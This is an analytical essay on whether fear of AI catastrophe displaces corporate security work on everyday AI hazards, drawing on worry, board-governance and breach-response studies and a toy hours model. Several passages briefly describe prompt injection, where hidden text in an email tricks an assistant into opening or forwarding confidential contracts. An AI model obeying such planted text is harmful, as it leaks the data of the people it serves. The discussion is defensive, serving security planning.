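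The climate share of UK tweets fell too much for the added pandemic tweets alone to explain the drop. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5% of the UK total between March and August 2020. Adding that many tweets to an otherwise unchanged stream would have lowered the climate share only from 0.145% to about 0.143%. People must also have tweeted less about the climate relative to subjects other than the pandemic.

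The emotional content of the tweets is better evidence for a finite pool of worry than their number. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extended the analysis to nearly 24 million climate tweets from 2018 to 2022, using three word lists to score their emotion. Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions declined during COVID-19 surges, even with controls for news coverage, natural disasters and political events.

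Even this doesn't show that individuals became less worried, because different people may have been tweeting. If the most anxious users switched to posting about the virus while campaign groups kept up their routine climate posts, the average climate tweet would become calmer even if nobody's feelings changed. In the surveys, Evensen and colleagues asked whether climate change was real and serious, but someone can believe both and no longer worry about it. They suggest that future studies measure feelings more directly.

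An established worry may also be harder to displace. Evensen and colleagues suspect that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which would explain why the 2008 recession seemed to reduce concern about it and the pandemic didn't. Worry about prompt injection is far less established, so a director who first heard of it last month could forget it much more easily than a voter could forget climate change.

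In the 2025 analysis, the association between COVID-19 surges and calmer tweets about climate change was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. If scares about AI follow the same pattern, they will displace worry about other threats most in the first months.

Displacement can also run in one direction only. Working with colleagues, Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, studied public concerns in 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. They used a Lotka–Volterra model, which ecologists use to describe how species that compete with or eat one another grow and shrink. In its simplest form, the growth of concern about the environment, E, depends on the level of concern about the economy, M:

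dE/dt = E(r + aE + bM)

In this equation, r is how fast environmental concern would grow from a low level on its own, a is the effect of its current level on that growth, and b is the effect of economic concern. A negative b means that economic worry lowers environmental worry, as the finite pool of worry predicts, and a positive b means that it raises it, as affect generalization predicts. A second equation has its own coefficient for the effect of environmental concern on economic concern, which can differ from b.

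Rising concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment, while rising concern about the environment often helped concern about the economy grow. The researchers propose a "pyramid of worries", with basic concerns like the economy at the bottom and the environment, which most other worries can displace, at the top. Any placement of AI hazards in this pyramid is a guess, but worry about a leak that could get a director fired next month is closer to economic worry than worry about extinction is. Everyday hazards might therefore displace worry about catastrophe more readily than the reverse.

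### An experiment with pandemic news

It is hard to isolate the effect of worry in the surveys and tweet counts from 2020 and 2021, because the pandemic changed people's lives as well as their worries. Ekinci and Van Lange therefore ran two preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data, to test the finite pool of worry directly against affect generalization.

Two experiments in May 2021 each had about 400 participants in the UK. Half read a gloomy article about COVID-19 and wrote down what worried them most about the pandemic. The other half read about the history of doors and wrote about what they would look for when buying one. Everyone then decided how much of a possible £10 bonus to give to charity. The charity worked on climate change in the first experiment and on helping refugees in the second. The COVID-19 readers should have given less than the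 other group if worry is finite, and more if worry spreads from one threat to another.

Reading about COVID-19 made participants more anxious but hardly changed their donations. On a scale from 0 to 100, average anxiety was 47 after reading about COVID-19 and 36 after reading about doors in the first experiment, and 47 and 32 in the second. The COVID-19 readers gave about 5 pence more to the climate charity and 21 pence more to the refugee charity, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the climate donation ran from 56 pence less to 65 pence more, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely but a small one is possible. The groups also didn't differ in what they said they intended to do about climate change or refugees.

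Ekinci and Van Lange offer several explanations. Displacement and spreading might both have happened and cancelled each other out, or the anxiety might have worn off too quickly to affect the donations. The people who read about doors were also living through a pandemic, so they may already have been worrying a lot about COVID-19.

In a less formal analysis, people who felt closer to the pandemic, for instance through their own or a relative's direct experience, gave more to both charities. This suggests affect generalization, but these people may also differ in other ways. Among all participants, those who were more anxious after reading donated more in the climate experiment but not in the refugee one.

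These experiments are more relevant to companies than the surveys are, because a few participants actually received the bonus and gave some of it away. But participants were choosing between a charity and themselves. None had to divide the money between fighting COVID-19 and fighting climate change, which would more closely resemble a security team's choice between two hazards.

### Headlines about AI catastrophe

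*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the distraction claim. Its three preregistered experiments had 10,800 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Study 1 (1 February 2024) had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 (21 May 2024) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (13 June 2024) had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

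Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality or sensationalism.

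Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used three kinds of question:

- Capability: how likely AI is to cause, or be capable of causing, the problem (1 to 5 in Study 1, and both 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 in Study 3).
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years (1 to 10, Studies 2 and 3).
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened (1 to 10, Studies 2 and 3).

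They added the questions about likelihood and impact after Study 1 because they realized the capability question might mix the two. Someone could give a high capability score because a harm seems likely or because it seems severe.

The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed average ratings. The p-values are corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69.

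| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 |
| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
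| Likelihood, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates of their effect on ratings of present harms are also positive, though only the Study 1 estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero. If worry were finite, these estimates should have been negative. The Study 1 estimate is weak evidence of affect generalization, and the effect was smaller in Study 3.

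The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in Study 2, which just misses significance after the correction. It didn't recur in Study 3. The two results differ by 0.53 points, more than chance alone would usually produce. This may be because participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen present harm, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Study 2 also included Britons, which could be another reason.

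A real drop in this rating wouldn't necessarily mean that people had stopped worrying. Someone who has just read about human extinction might call job losses less significant by comparison and still be just as afraid of losing their job.

Study 3 doesn't rule out a small distraction effect either. Its uncorrected p-value for impact (0.45) implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4 on the ten-point scale. The experiments are strong evidence against the large loss of concern that the strongest versions of the distraction claim would roughly predict.

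In every group in Study 3, participants thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms than existential ones and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harm would mean the end of humanity. This suggests that people don't use the top of an impact scale very literally.

In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the research, Hoes concludes that talking about distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The experiments show only that reading about catastrophe doesn't by itself push present harms out of people's minds, and something else might do so in some settings.

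### When people can name or choose only a few harms

The ratings that Hoes and Gilardi analysed can't show much about finite attention, because a participant could give every harm a 10. Two other studies from 2025 gave participants less freedom in how they answered.

In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people, mostly students and professionals in technical fields, how a health AI could help or hurt its users. One such system estimated stress from video of a person's face. Everyone wrote at least two good uses and two bad ones. Fifteen people did this straight after a short tutorial. Another fifteen first read one story in which the AI helped someone and one in which it did harm, and the last fifteen explored such stories in a discussion with AI-simulated experts.

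The researchers sorted the harms that people named into 17 types and measured their variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all named harms that belong to type i. H is 0 if everyone names the same type and 1 if people name two types equally often, and it rises by 1 each time the number of equally common types doubles. Entropy was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 among those who only read the stories and 3.70 among those who also had the discussion. These values correspond to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types of harm.

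This seems to support the spillover hypothesis, since vivid stories made people think of harms they would otherwise have missed, but the counts also show some displacement. The control group named 62 harms and the discussion group 68, so the extra variety came mostly from naming the common types less often. Privacy violations, the closest type to data exposure, fell from 14 mentions (22.6%) in the control group to 10 (14.5%) with stories alone and 8 (11.8%) with discussion. With so few people, that decline could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if people list only a few harms and a story gives them new ones to list.

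Zhao and colleagues call the study exploratory, and its significance tests probably overstate the evidence. They report t statistics as large as 686, which is hardly possible with 45 people and presumably comes from treating computer-generated resamples as extra participants. The two people who sorted the harms agreed only moderately. More importantly, each story was about a single health AI rather than a catastrophe. One AI monitored older people with dementia through sound and sensors, for example, and another estimated carbohydrates from photos of meals. The study suggests that a concrete story about an AI tool can broaden what people look for, and a board might get the same benefit from a story about a hidden line in a sales email, but the study doesn't show that a story about extinction would work as well.

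*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) directly compared messages about extinction with messages about more ordinary subjects. The study surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The study aimed to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

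Of the six themes, messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

The distraction claim assumes that talk of catastrophe is gripping enough to draw people's attention away from other harms. These results cast some doubt on that, at least for members of the public choosing what to act on. But the method only ranks messages against each other and doesn't measure how much any of them moves people. It also doesn't test whether hearing about extinction makes a message about jobs less effective. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organizations and want to mobilize the public, so they have a stake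 in which messages work. They conclude that worry about everyday harms can build support for measures against AI's larger risks, which would be spillover in the opposite direction from the one companies hope for.

### From survey participants to directors

Hoes and Gilardi's result is the best available evidence on whether catastrophic framing reduces concern about present harms, but it is only indirect evidence about how companies choose their defences. Participants read five headlines once, whereas a company director may have heard about AI catastrophe for years from colleagues, vendors and the news. The control group had also lived through the extinction statement of 2023 and the coverage that followed, much as Ekinci and Van Lange's control group had lived through the pandemic. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a little more catastrophic framing on people who have already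 had some, not the effect of the earlier coverage.

Hoes and Gilardi discuss present harms including bias, misinformation and job losses, but not prompt injection or leaks of company data. Most people already have an opinion about AI and jobs, and a few headlines may not shift it. Concern about prompt injection could be easier to displace because it is newer and weaker. But if a director has never heard of prompt injection, a frightening article about AI can't lower her concern about it, and might lead her to ask the security team about it.

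Participants also didn't have to divide a budget or set an agenda, so they could be very worried about everything without having to prioritize. The pandemic studies suggest that this matters, because attention to climate change fell sharply in the same data where worry hardly changed.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of these experiments with executives or security managers. A replication could give some managers an article about AI catastrophe and others an article about something dull, then have them all divide a budget among specific controls, including limits on what an email assistant can open. Half of each group could be allowed to request more money. If the managers who read about catastrophe cut everyday controls only when the budget was fixed, the budget would be causing the crowding out. If they cut those controls even when they could request more,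 the article probably changed their priorities.

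## How a worry becomes a budget and a control

Before a director's fear of AI leads to restrictions on an email assistant, someone has to raise the subject at a meeting, the CISO has to answer, the company has to find the money, and a skilled employee has to spend hours changing the settings and checking that they work. The effort can stall at any of these steps, or go into protection against a different hazard.

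### What reaches the agenda

Suppose the director reads about an AI-driven attack on a power grid five weeks before a board meeting that has twenty minutes set aside for the CISO's quarterly report. The director may ask about the article then, or a discussion of a lawsuit may run over and use up that time, but she is equally worried either way.

*Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) argues that details like these explain much of what companies do. In this view, decision-makers act on the issues and answers they focus on, and their focus depends on their situation. The firm's rules, resources and relationships determine which people, issues and answers come together in that situation. A company can therefore neglect something that worries all its directors if no meeting or role deals with it, while an annual review can keep it working on something that worries none of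 them.

What a company funds depends on the solutions available as well as the issues raised. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (2024) defines a company's strategy as its pattern of attention, meaning the time and effort it gives to a set of issues and a set of possible actions. If the security team already has a costed plan to review what AI tools can access, the CISO can offer it when the director asks about the power grid. Without such a plan, a vendor's product may be the only option available.

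Reporting lines also affect what the board hears. Moore, Dynes and Chang interviewed 40 executives, most of them CISOs, for *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015). In retail and government, the CISO typically reported to the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the organization's IT, but no CISO in finance did. A CISO whose boss has just bought the email assistant may find it awkward to tell the board that the assistant can open too much. Some CISOs still preferred to work within IT. One explained that this gave him control of both the security policy and the systems that enforce it.

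The attention-based view is better at explaining how a subject got onto an agenda than at predicting which subject will. Brielmaier and Friesl (2022), in *The attention-based view*, call the research based on it "complex and incoherent". Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, include control systems, communication, corporate governance and incentives among the things that steer attention, a list broad enough to fit almost any outcome. The view is compatible with both crowding out and spillover. A fixed twenty-minute slot makes crowding out more likely, while a standing agenda item on the company's own AI tools lets a scare about AI prompt useful discussion of those tools.

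### The board's question and the CISO's answer

*Inexpert Supervision*, a field study in *Management Science*, describes what happens when boards do discuss cybersecurity. The researchers held 41 interviews with 20 directors, 11 executives responsible for security and 7 consultants. Only five of the directors had expertise in cybersecurity, but even that is a high share. Of 1,000 randomly chosen US public companies the researchers checked, fewer than 15% disclosed having any such director.

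Several CISOs said they got more questions after the press reported a big breach. Directors without expertise tended to ask whether the same thing could happen to their company, and some participants said this interest faded with the news. Expert directors' interest stayed fairly constant. A vivid threat can therefore reach the agenda quickly and drop off it before the organization finishes installing a control.

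The same amount of board attention can also do very different amounts of good. One expert director pressed for an independent review, and the company's CISO credited the director with forcing real improvements. At another company, a director without expertise volunteered for regular detailed meetings with the CIO and CISO. The CIO described each meeting as three to four hours of training for the director, so the director's concern took up time the two executives could have spent fixing problems.

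Boards with little security expertise leave CISOs a lot of room to interpret their questions. Many directors relied on the CISO to explain what a good security programme looks like, and one CISO gave the board a list of questions to ask. A CISO with that much influence can answer a question about power grids by describing what the email assistant can open, so a catastrophic framing would lead to protection against an everyday hazard.

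The CISO can also use the same influence to reassure everyone. The researchers surveyed another 33 CISOs, whose median estimate was that 40% of CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. These are guesses about other people's behaviour, so they may partly reflect gossip. But one CISO they interviewed described a CIO who refused to show the board measures that reflected badly on the company's security spending.

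All five expert directors, and 12 of the 13 executives and consultants who gave a view, said that expertise substantially affects the questions directors ask. Only 3 of the 13 non-expert directors agreed. The experts may well be right, but they stand to benefit if boards value expertise.

### How companies choose what to fund

Moore and colleagues conducted their interviews in 2015, after a run of highly publicized breaches. Of the participants, 88% reported that their security budgets had grown, and the rest reported no change. When asked why senior management was so supportive, most interviewees mentioned breaches in the news, especially the one at the health insurer Anthem. One CISO, whose budget had nearly doubled, had never had a request turned down and attributed this to "the hype". Five participants felt they lacked support, and their firms had not had security problems recently.

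Fear seems to have enlarged these budgets, but the CISOs mostly divided them by other means. When asked to rank their top three ways of setting priorities, they most often chose industry best practices and frameworks, which are structured methods for assessing risks and the controls against them. Past attacks on their own firms came third. Quantitative measures such as return on investment came fourth, and most CISOs who chose these measures ranked them last of their three.

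A framework can keep everyday work, such as access reviews, from being dropped when a scare is in the news, but only if people follow it. One CISO said his team often ignored the ten highest risks in its framework and worked on the eleventh, which the team believed was the most important. He began to wonder why they were putting so much effort into the framework.

Few CISOs presented expected losses to their boards. One said he had "steered clear of FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). His example of FUD was telling the board there was a 20% chance of a $20 million breach over five years. That is an ordinary estimate of expected loss, but he thought it wouldn't persuade executives. If his view is common, a CISO who knows that the email assistant has a higher expected loss than an AI-driven shutdown may never tell the board.

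More recent work suggests that AI hazards also compete for attention with concerns that have little to do with AI. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beyond the firewall* (2026), interviewees ranked cyber risks from suppliers and other third parties among their top governance priorities. This priority could help the company defend against prompt injection if it buys its email assistant from a vendor and reviews the product.

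### How companies react to breaches at their peers

Like catastrophic framing, a data breach at a similar company frightens people without harming their own firm. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, found that after breaches at their peers, unaffected firms later reported fewer material weaknesses in their internal controls, which are serious flaws in the checks behind a company's financial reports. They were also more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management. The drop in reported weaknesses held when Ashraf counted only those related to IT.

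This is some of the best evidence that a scare can improve protection in general, but it is an association, and the weaknesses concern financial reporting rather than AI tools. A company can also learn something specific about its own risks from a breach at a competitor, while an article about human extinction gives its security team much less to act on.

Companies can also respond to a scare without adding any controls. Garg's *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings* found that firms raised their cash holdings from 23% to 26.87% of assets after an attack, and that similar firms in the same industry and area also held more cash. Cash helps a company survive a shutdown but doesn't stop an AI assistant from forwarding contracts.

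Total spending is weak evidence of a scare's effects. *Information security breaches and IT security investments* cites estimates by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on information security grew by 7.9% in 2014, after a huge breach at the retailer Target, and by 8.2% in 2015. Spending might have grown about as fast without the breach, and the totals don't show which controls organizations bought.

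In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022) matched breach records with online job advertisements to see how recruiting changed at breached firms relative to other firms. Breached firms became about two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job, and their likelihood of advertising a legal or public relations job rose by a similar amount. Breaches of paper records had no such effect on cybersecurity hiring.

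The researchers also measured public scrutiny through online news mentions and Google searches. When a breach attracted more scrutiny, firms shifted their job ads from lawyers and publicists toward security staff. Publicity seems to have made the response more substantial. But the scrutiny concerned a failure that had already happened at that firm, and outsiders cannot see whether a company has restricted its email assistant.

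### Selling security through fear

If fear enlarges budgets, vendors have a reason to spread it. One CISO told Moore and colleagues that vendors contacted him ten times a day, each claiming to have a tool that would solve all his problems. A vendor could easily use fear of an AI catastrophe to make such a pitch, by sending a company an article about the power grid along with a price quote for an "AI threat" product.

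Most of the CISOs said that such pitches don't work on them. The one who got ten calls a day ignored them all. That CISO started from a gap in the company's defences and looked for products to fill it. Of the CISOs interviewed, 85% felt they had enough information to choose a control. They relied on research firms, trials of competing products and, above all, other CISOs' experience.

These answers deserve some scepticism, because few people admit to buying things out of fear. The participants also trusted their own judgement much more than their peers'. While 46% thought their own organization spent about the right amount on security, only 7% thought so of their peers, and 29% volunteered that their peers were spending in the wrong areas. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and recruited most of the participants.

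Fear can also affect security decisions through senior management, bypassing the CISO. Executives would read or hear about a promising technology and ask the CISO to evaluate it. One CISO wanted to reply that if a *Wall Street Journal* article could change the company's strategy, the company should probably fire him. Another had to explain to colleagues why he wouldn't buy biometric scanners, which they wanted because other firms had them. He thought the scanners would raise costs without stopping attacks. Evaluating such requests takes time even when the CISO says no.

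A CISO may describe a threat in frightening terms to get a larger budget, or play it down to look competent. The filtering that *Inexpert Supervision* describes consisted of overstating performance or understating risks. The interviews show that fear-based selling happens and sometimes reaches executives, but they don't measure how many purchases result from it or whether those purchases replace everyday controls.

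### Stopping after one action

Once a company has bought something to counter a threat, its directors may feel they have dealt with it. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, calls this single-action bias. People worried about a risk tend to take one step against it and then stop, even when further steps would help and the first wasn't the most effective. Weber's explanation is that worry prompts people to act and goes away as soon as they have done something.

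Weber's examples come from medicine and farming. Radiologists often stop searching an X-ray after finding one abnormality and so miss others. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming tended to change their production, change how they priced their crops or lobby the government, but hardly any did more than one. In a later study, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (correlation −0.52) or to buy crop insurance (−0.47).

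The farmers' choices could also have explanations other than relief from worry. A farmer with a full grain store can wait out a bad year, and so needs insurance less. Farmers also have limited money, so paying for one kind of protection leaves less for another.

Noll, Filatova and Need (2022), in *One and done?*, found the opposite pattern among households at risk of flooding. They surveyed 4,688 people in coastal areas of the United States, China, Indonesia and the Netherlands about eight structural changes to a home, such as raising the ground floor or fitting valves that stop water from flowing back up the pipes. For each change, the intention to make it was stronger among households that had already made more changes and among those that planned more of the others.

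Some households may be keener on flood protection or better able to afford it, which would make all their answers rise together. Many people also never do what they tell a survey they intend to do. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to stop after one measure. When Noll and colleagues accounted for the links between measures, worry also had much less influence on the intention to take any particular one. They suggest that worry helps determine whether a household acts at all, while the household's capacity determines which measures it takes.

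*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on companies. It compares 102 US organizations that had disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries, using a commercial database of the security products each one had in 2018 and 2022. The extra change in the table is the attacked group's change minus the comparison group's, estimated from the unrounded data.

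| Average number covered | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Comparison, 2018 | Comparison, 2022 | Extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five basic security functions | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | +0.47 |
| Twelve product categories | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | +0.86 |
| Four core categories | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | +0.64 |

The five functions come from a US government framework and run from identifying what needs protection to recovering from an attack. All three extra changes are statistically significant, so attacked organizations did not generally respond with a single kind of product. But these organizations had been attacked, which is a much stronger prompt to act than reading about an attack. Two to three years also passed between the attacks and the second measurement, so some may have stopped after one purchase and bought more later.

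These data can also count one purchase as several. Attacked organizations moved toward large vendors and vendors that sell products in more than one category, so a single contract may add three categories to the count even if the board then loses interest. The database records which products a company has, but not whether anyone has set them up properly.

### Why money moves faster than skilled time

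After a scare, a board can increase the security budget within a quarter, but the number of people who know how the company's systems fit together grows much more slowly. In 2015, Moore and colleagues found that 40% of participants had met some resistance to their budget requests, often because management doubted that the security team could carry out so many projects. My TechDecisions quoted Moore as saying that some managers wanted to fund security faster than their CISOs could staff it.

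Several CISOs said hiring was slow. One had three positions open for months before finding two suitable candidates, and another lost a candidate to an offer $30,000 higher. Bana and colleagues found that the increase in cybersecurity job advertisements was largest three months after a firm announced its breach. After advertising, a firm still has to interview candidates, wait out a notice period and give the new employee weeks to learn the systems, so the extra skilled hours arrive even later.

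Skilled cybersecurity staff are still hard to find. The World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity jobs on the rise as US industries navigate economic uncertainty* (2025) reports that only 14% of organizations have the talent they need to meet their security goals. *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States and found that talent shortages were a barrier to investment, along with limited resources and cultural resistance.

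A company with plenty of money but not enough time can buy a tool and get little from it. Some CISOs in the 2015 interviews had decided against data-loss-prevention software, which detects confidential information leaving the company, because they didn't have the capacity to act on what it reported. More money for licences wouldn't have helped. Hajizada and colleagues also cite research by Wang and colleagues, who found that companies spent more on IT after a breach but started fewer new IT projects, so projects can be crowded out even when the budget grows.

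A company can get hours sooner by postponing less important projects or by bringing in contractors, who can start within weeks, although someone on the staff has to brief them. AI agents can also now do some of the reviewing of settings and logs. How quickly a company takes these steps after a scare affects how much everyday work the scare displaces.

In government, money can be as inflexible as time. One US federal CISO told Moore and colleagues that if he saw a new threat in 2014, he had to put it in his purchasing plan for 2017. Extra money for security also almost always had to come from something else. A worried agency may therefore have to choose between hazards even when a worried company could pay for protection against both.

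### Shared and specific controls

Restricting what the email assistant can open applies least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. Least privilege is a shared control, meaning it works against both a vivid threat and an everyday hazard. Other shared controls include logging, which records what people and programs do, and an asset inventory, which lists the company's systems and tools. The table shows how some shared and specific controls would apply to an AI-driven shutdown and to the two everyday hazards.

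| Control | AI-driven shutdown | Prompt injection | Data exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits how far an attacker can get with one stolen account | Limits what a tricked assistant can open or send | Limits what an assistant can reveal to staff |
| Logging | Helps staff notice an intruder | Records what the assistant did | Helps trace a leak |
| Asset inventory | Reveals forgotten systems that need protection | Reveals assistants that read mail from strangers | Can reveal shadow AI |
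| Offline backups | Speed up recovery | Little help | Little help |
| Filter for hidden text in emails | Little help | Catches some attacks | Helps only when hidden text causes the leak |

One financial CISO interviewed by Moore and colleagues built his whole strategy around this kind of overlap. He reasoned that attackers have almost unlimited ways to get in, but that the later stages of their attacks are much the same. For example, anyone stealing data eventually has to get it out of the company. He therefore concentrated first on the later stages and gave priority to defences that worked against many kinds of attack.

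The growth Hajizada and colleagues found among attacked organizations included shared controls. Two of their four core categories are software that manages who can access what and systems that collect and analyse logs. Asset inventories were much rarer. Only 3.7% of firms used an IT asset management product, although the database may miss some products and a company can keep an inventory in a spreadsheet.

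A shared control helps with everyday AI hazards only if someone sets it up to do so. Access software that covers every employee but not the email assistant won't stop the assistant from opening client contracts, and logs are of little use if nobody reads them. How well a control for one hazard protects against another therefore depends on how much time skilled staff spend on it, as well as on which product the company buys. If the team preparing for an AI-driven shutdown has two days to tighten access, it may cover only the servers that keep the business running and never get to the assistant.

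### A simple model of crowding out

The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a result from any study. It estimates how a scare changes the hours that a security team spends on everyday AI hazards over one quarter, compared with what the team had planned:

Change in effort on everyday hazards = s×N + o×V − d×V

- N is the number of new staff hours that the scare brings in.
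- s is the share of those new hours that the team gives to everyday hazards.
- V is the number of hours that the team spends on the vivid threat.
- o is the share of V that also protects against everyday hazards.
- d is the share of V that the team takes from everyday work.

Suppose the power-grid article persuades the board to pay for a contractor for four weeks, which adds 160 hours. The team spends 40 of those hours on everyday hazards and the other 120 on preparing for an AI-driven shutdown. The preparation takes 400 hours in total, so the team also takes 100 hours from everyday work, such as reviewing the email assistant, and 180 from unrelated projects.

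If 10% of the work on the shutdown also protects against everyday hazards, the overlap counts as 40 hours. The change is then 40 + 40 − 100, a loss of 20 hours, so the scare has crowded out everyday work. If the overlap is 30%, it counts as 120 hours, and the change is 40 + 120 − 100, a gain of 60 hours. The change is zero when the overlap is d − s×N/V, which is 15% here.

The table shows how the result depends on new staff time if everything else stays the same.

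| New staff hours | Change with 10% overlap | Change with 30% overlap | Break-even overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | +20 | 0.25 |
| 160 | −20 | +60 | 0.15 |
| 320 | +20 | +100 | 0.05 |

Without new hours, the overlap has to be at least as large as the share taken from everyday work. A bigger scare can do more damage. If the team spent 800 hours on the shutdown but still got only 160 new hours, the break-even overlap would rise to 0.20.

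The model counts hours of work, not the protection they provide. An afternoon spent restricting the email assistant might prevent more leaks than a month of meetings about AI, and an hour of a contractor's work provides less protection than an hour from someone who knows the systems. The model also leaves out money spent on tools, which could save time or create more work.

Timing also matters, because a team that postpones its review of the assistant by three months leaves the company exposed for those months, even if it makes up the hours later. But a restriction set up during the scare can keep working for years after the board has lost interest. The terms also affect each other, since a CISO who chooses shared controls raises the overlap and may need to take fewer hours from everyday work.

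## What earlier scares did to other kinds of preparedness

Nobody seems to have measured how a security team spent its time before and after a scare about AI. Some earlier scares are better documented because they involved public money and ended in official inquiries. These records show how preparing for terrorism, smallpox, the Y2K computer bug and a "cyber Pearl Harbor" affected organizations' preparedness for ordinary hazards.

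### Terrorism grants before Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the US government's response to disasters. It was an independent agency until 2003, when it became part of the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. On August 29, 2005, Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast, the levees around New Orleans failed, and FEMA responded slowly. The storm killed 1,326 people, according to an official count from early 2006.

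If preparation for terrorism crowded out preparation for storms, the effect might appear in federal grants to states and emergency services. Some grants were for terrorism and others for all hazards, meaning any disaster whatever its cause. The table gives both in millions of dollars, using figures from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006).

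| Fiscal year | Terrorism | All hazards | All-hazards share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 | 103 | 44% |
| 2002 | 403 | 538 | 57% |
| 2003 | 2,500 | 918 | 27% |
| 2004 | 2,925 | 1,000 | 25% |
| 2005 | 2,385 | 960 | 29% |
| 2006 (proposed) | 2,640 | 720 | 21% |

All-hazards funding rose more than ninefold between 2001 and 2005, though its share of the total fell. In dollars, the scare didn't crowd out preparation for ordinary disasters. But of the $960 million in all-hazards funding in 2005, $715 million went to fire departments and only $180 million to the main grant for state and local emergency management. Louisiana's part of that grant grew from $4.0 million in 2000 to $5.8 million in 2005, which state officials said was roughly half of what they needed.

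Money spent preparing for terrorism could also help with storms. *Homeland Security* (2005), an audit published by Congress's Government Accountability Office seven weeks before Hurricane Katrina, examined the 36 capabilities that the Department of Homeland Security wanted police, fire and medical services to have. Thirty of them, such as search and rescue, apply to any disaster. Five of the other six concern preventing attacks, and nobody can prevent a hurricane. One expert told the auditors that the response at the Pentagon on September 11 had combined five familiar routines: plane crash, building fire, collapsed structure, crime scene and crowd control.

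That is far more overlap than spillover requires in the previous section's model, but the auditors counted capabilities rather than hours or dollars. Equipment made up 78% of planned spending under the main state terrorism grant, while planning took only about 10% of the 2004 funds. Equipment such as a radio can be used in both a chemical attack and a flood, but it doesn't replace a city's evacuation plan.

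Most of the grant recipients who commented on the emphasis thought it was wrong. The auditors interviewed a nonrandom sample of 69 emergency departments in ten states. Of the 39 that answered a question about whether DHS's training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards, 31 said no. Twelve of the 15 disaster scenarios DHS was planning around were terrorist attacks. In the ten years before Katrina, all 91 federal disaster and emergency declarations on the Gulf Coast were for natural hazards.

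According to *A Failure of Initiative*, a House select committee's 2006 report, Alabama held or joined about 50 training exercises a year, and state officials said that nearly all of them had to involve terrorism. The report also says that New Orleans's homeland security director, Terry Ebbert, couldn't get approval under the terrorism grants to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues. The grant rules alone don't explain the city's shortage of boats during Katrina, because a Senate committee's 2006 report, *Hurricane Katrina*, found that the city itself had repeatedly refused its fire and police departments money for boats. When the storm arrived, the fire department had none and the police had five.

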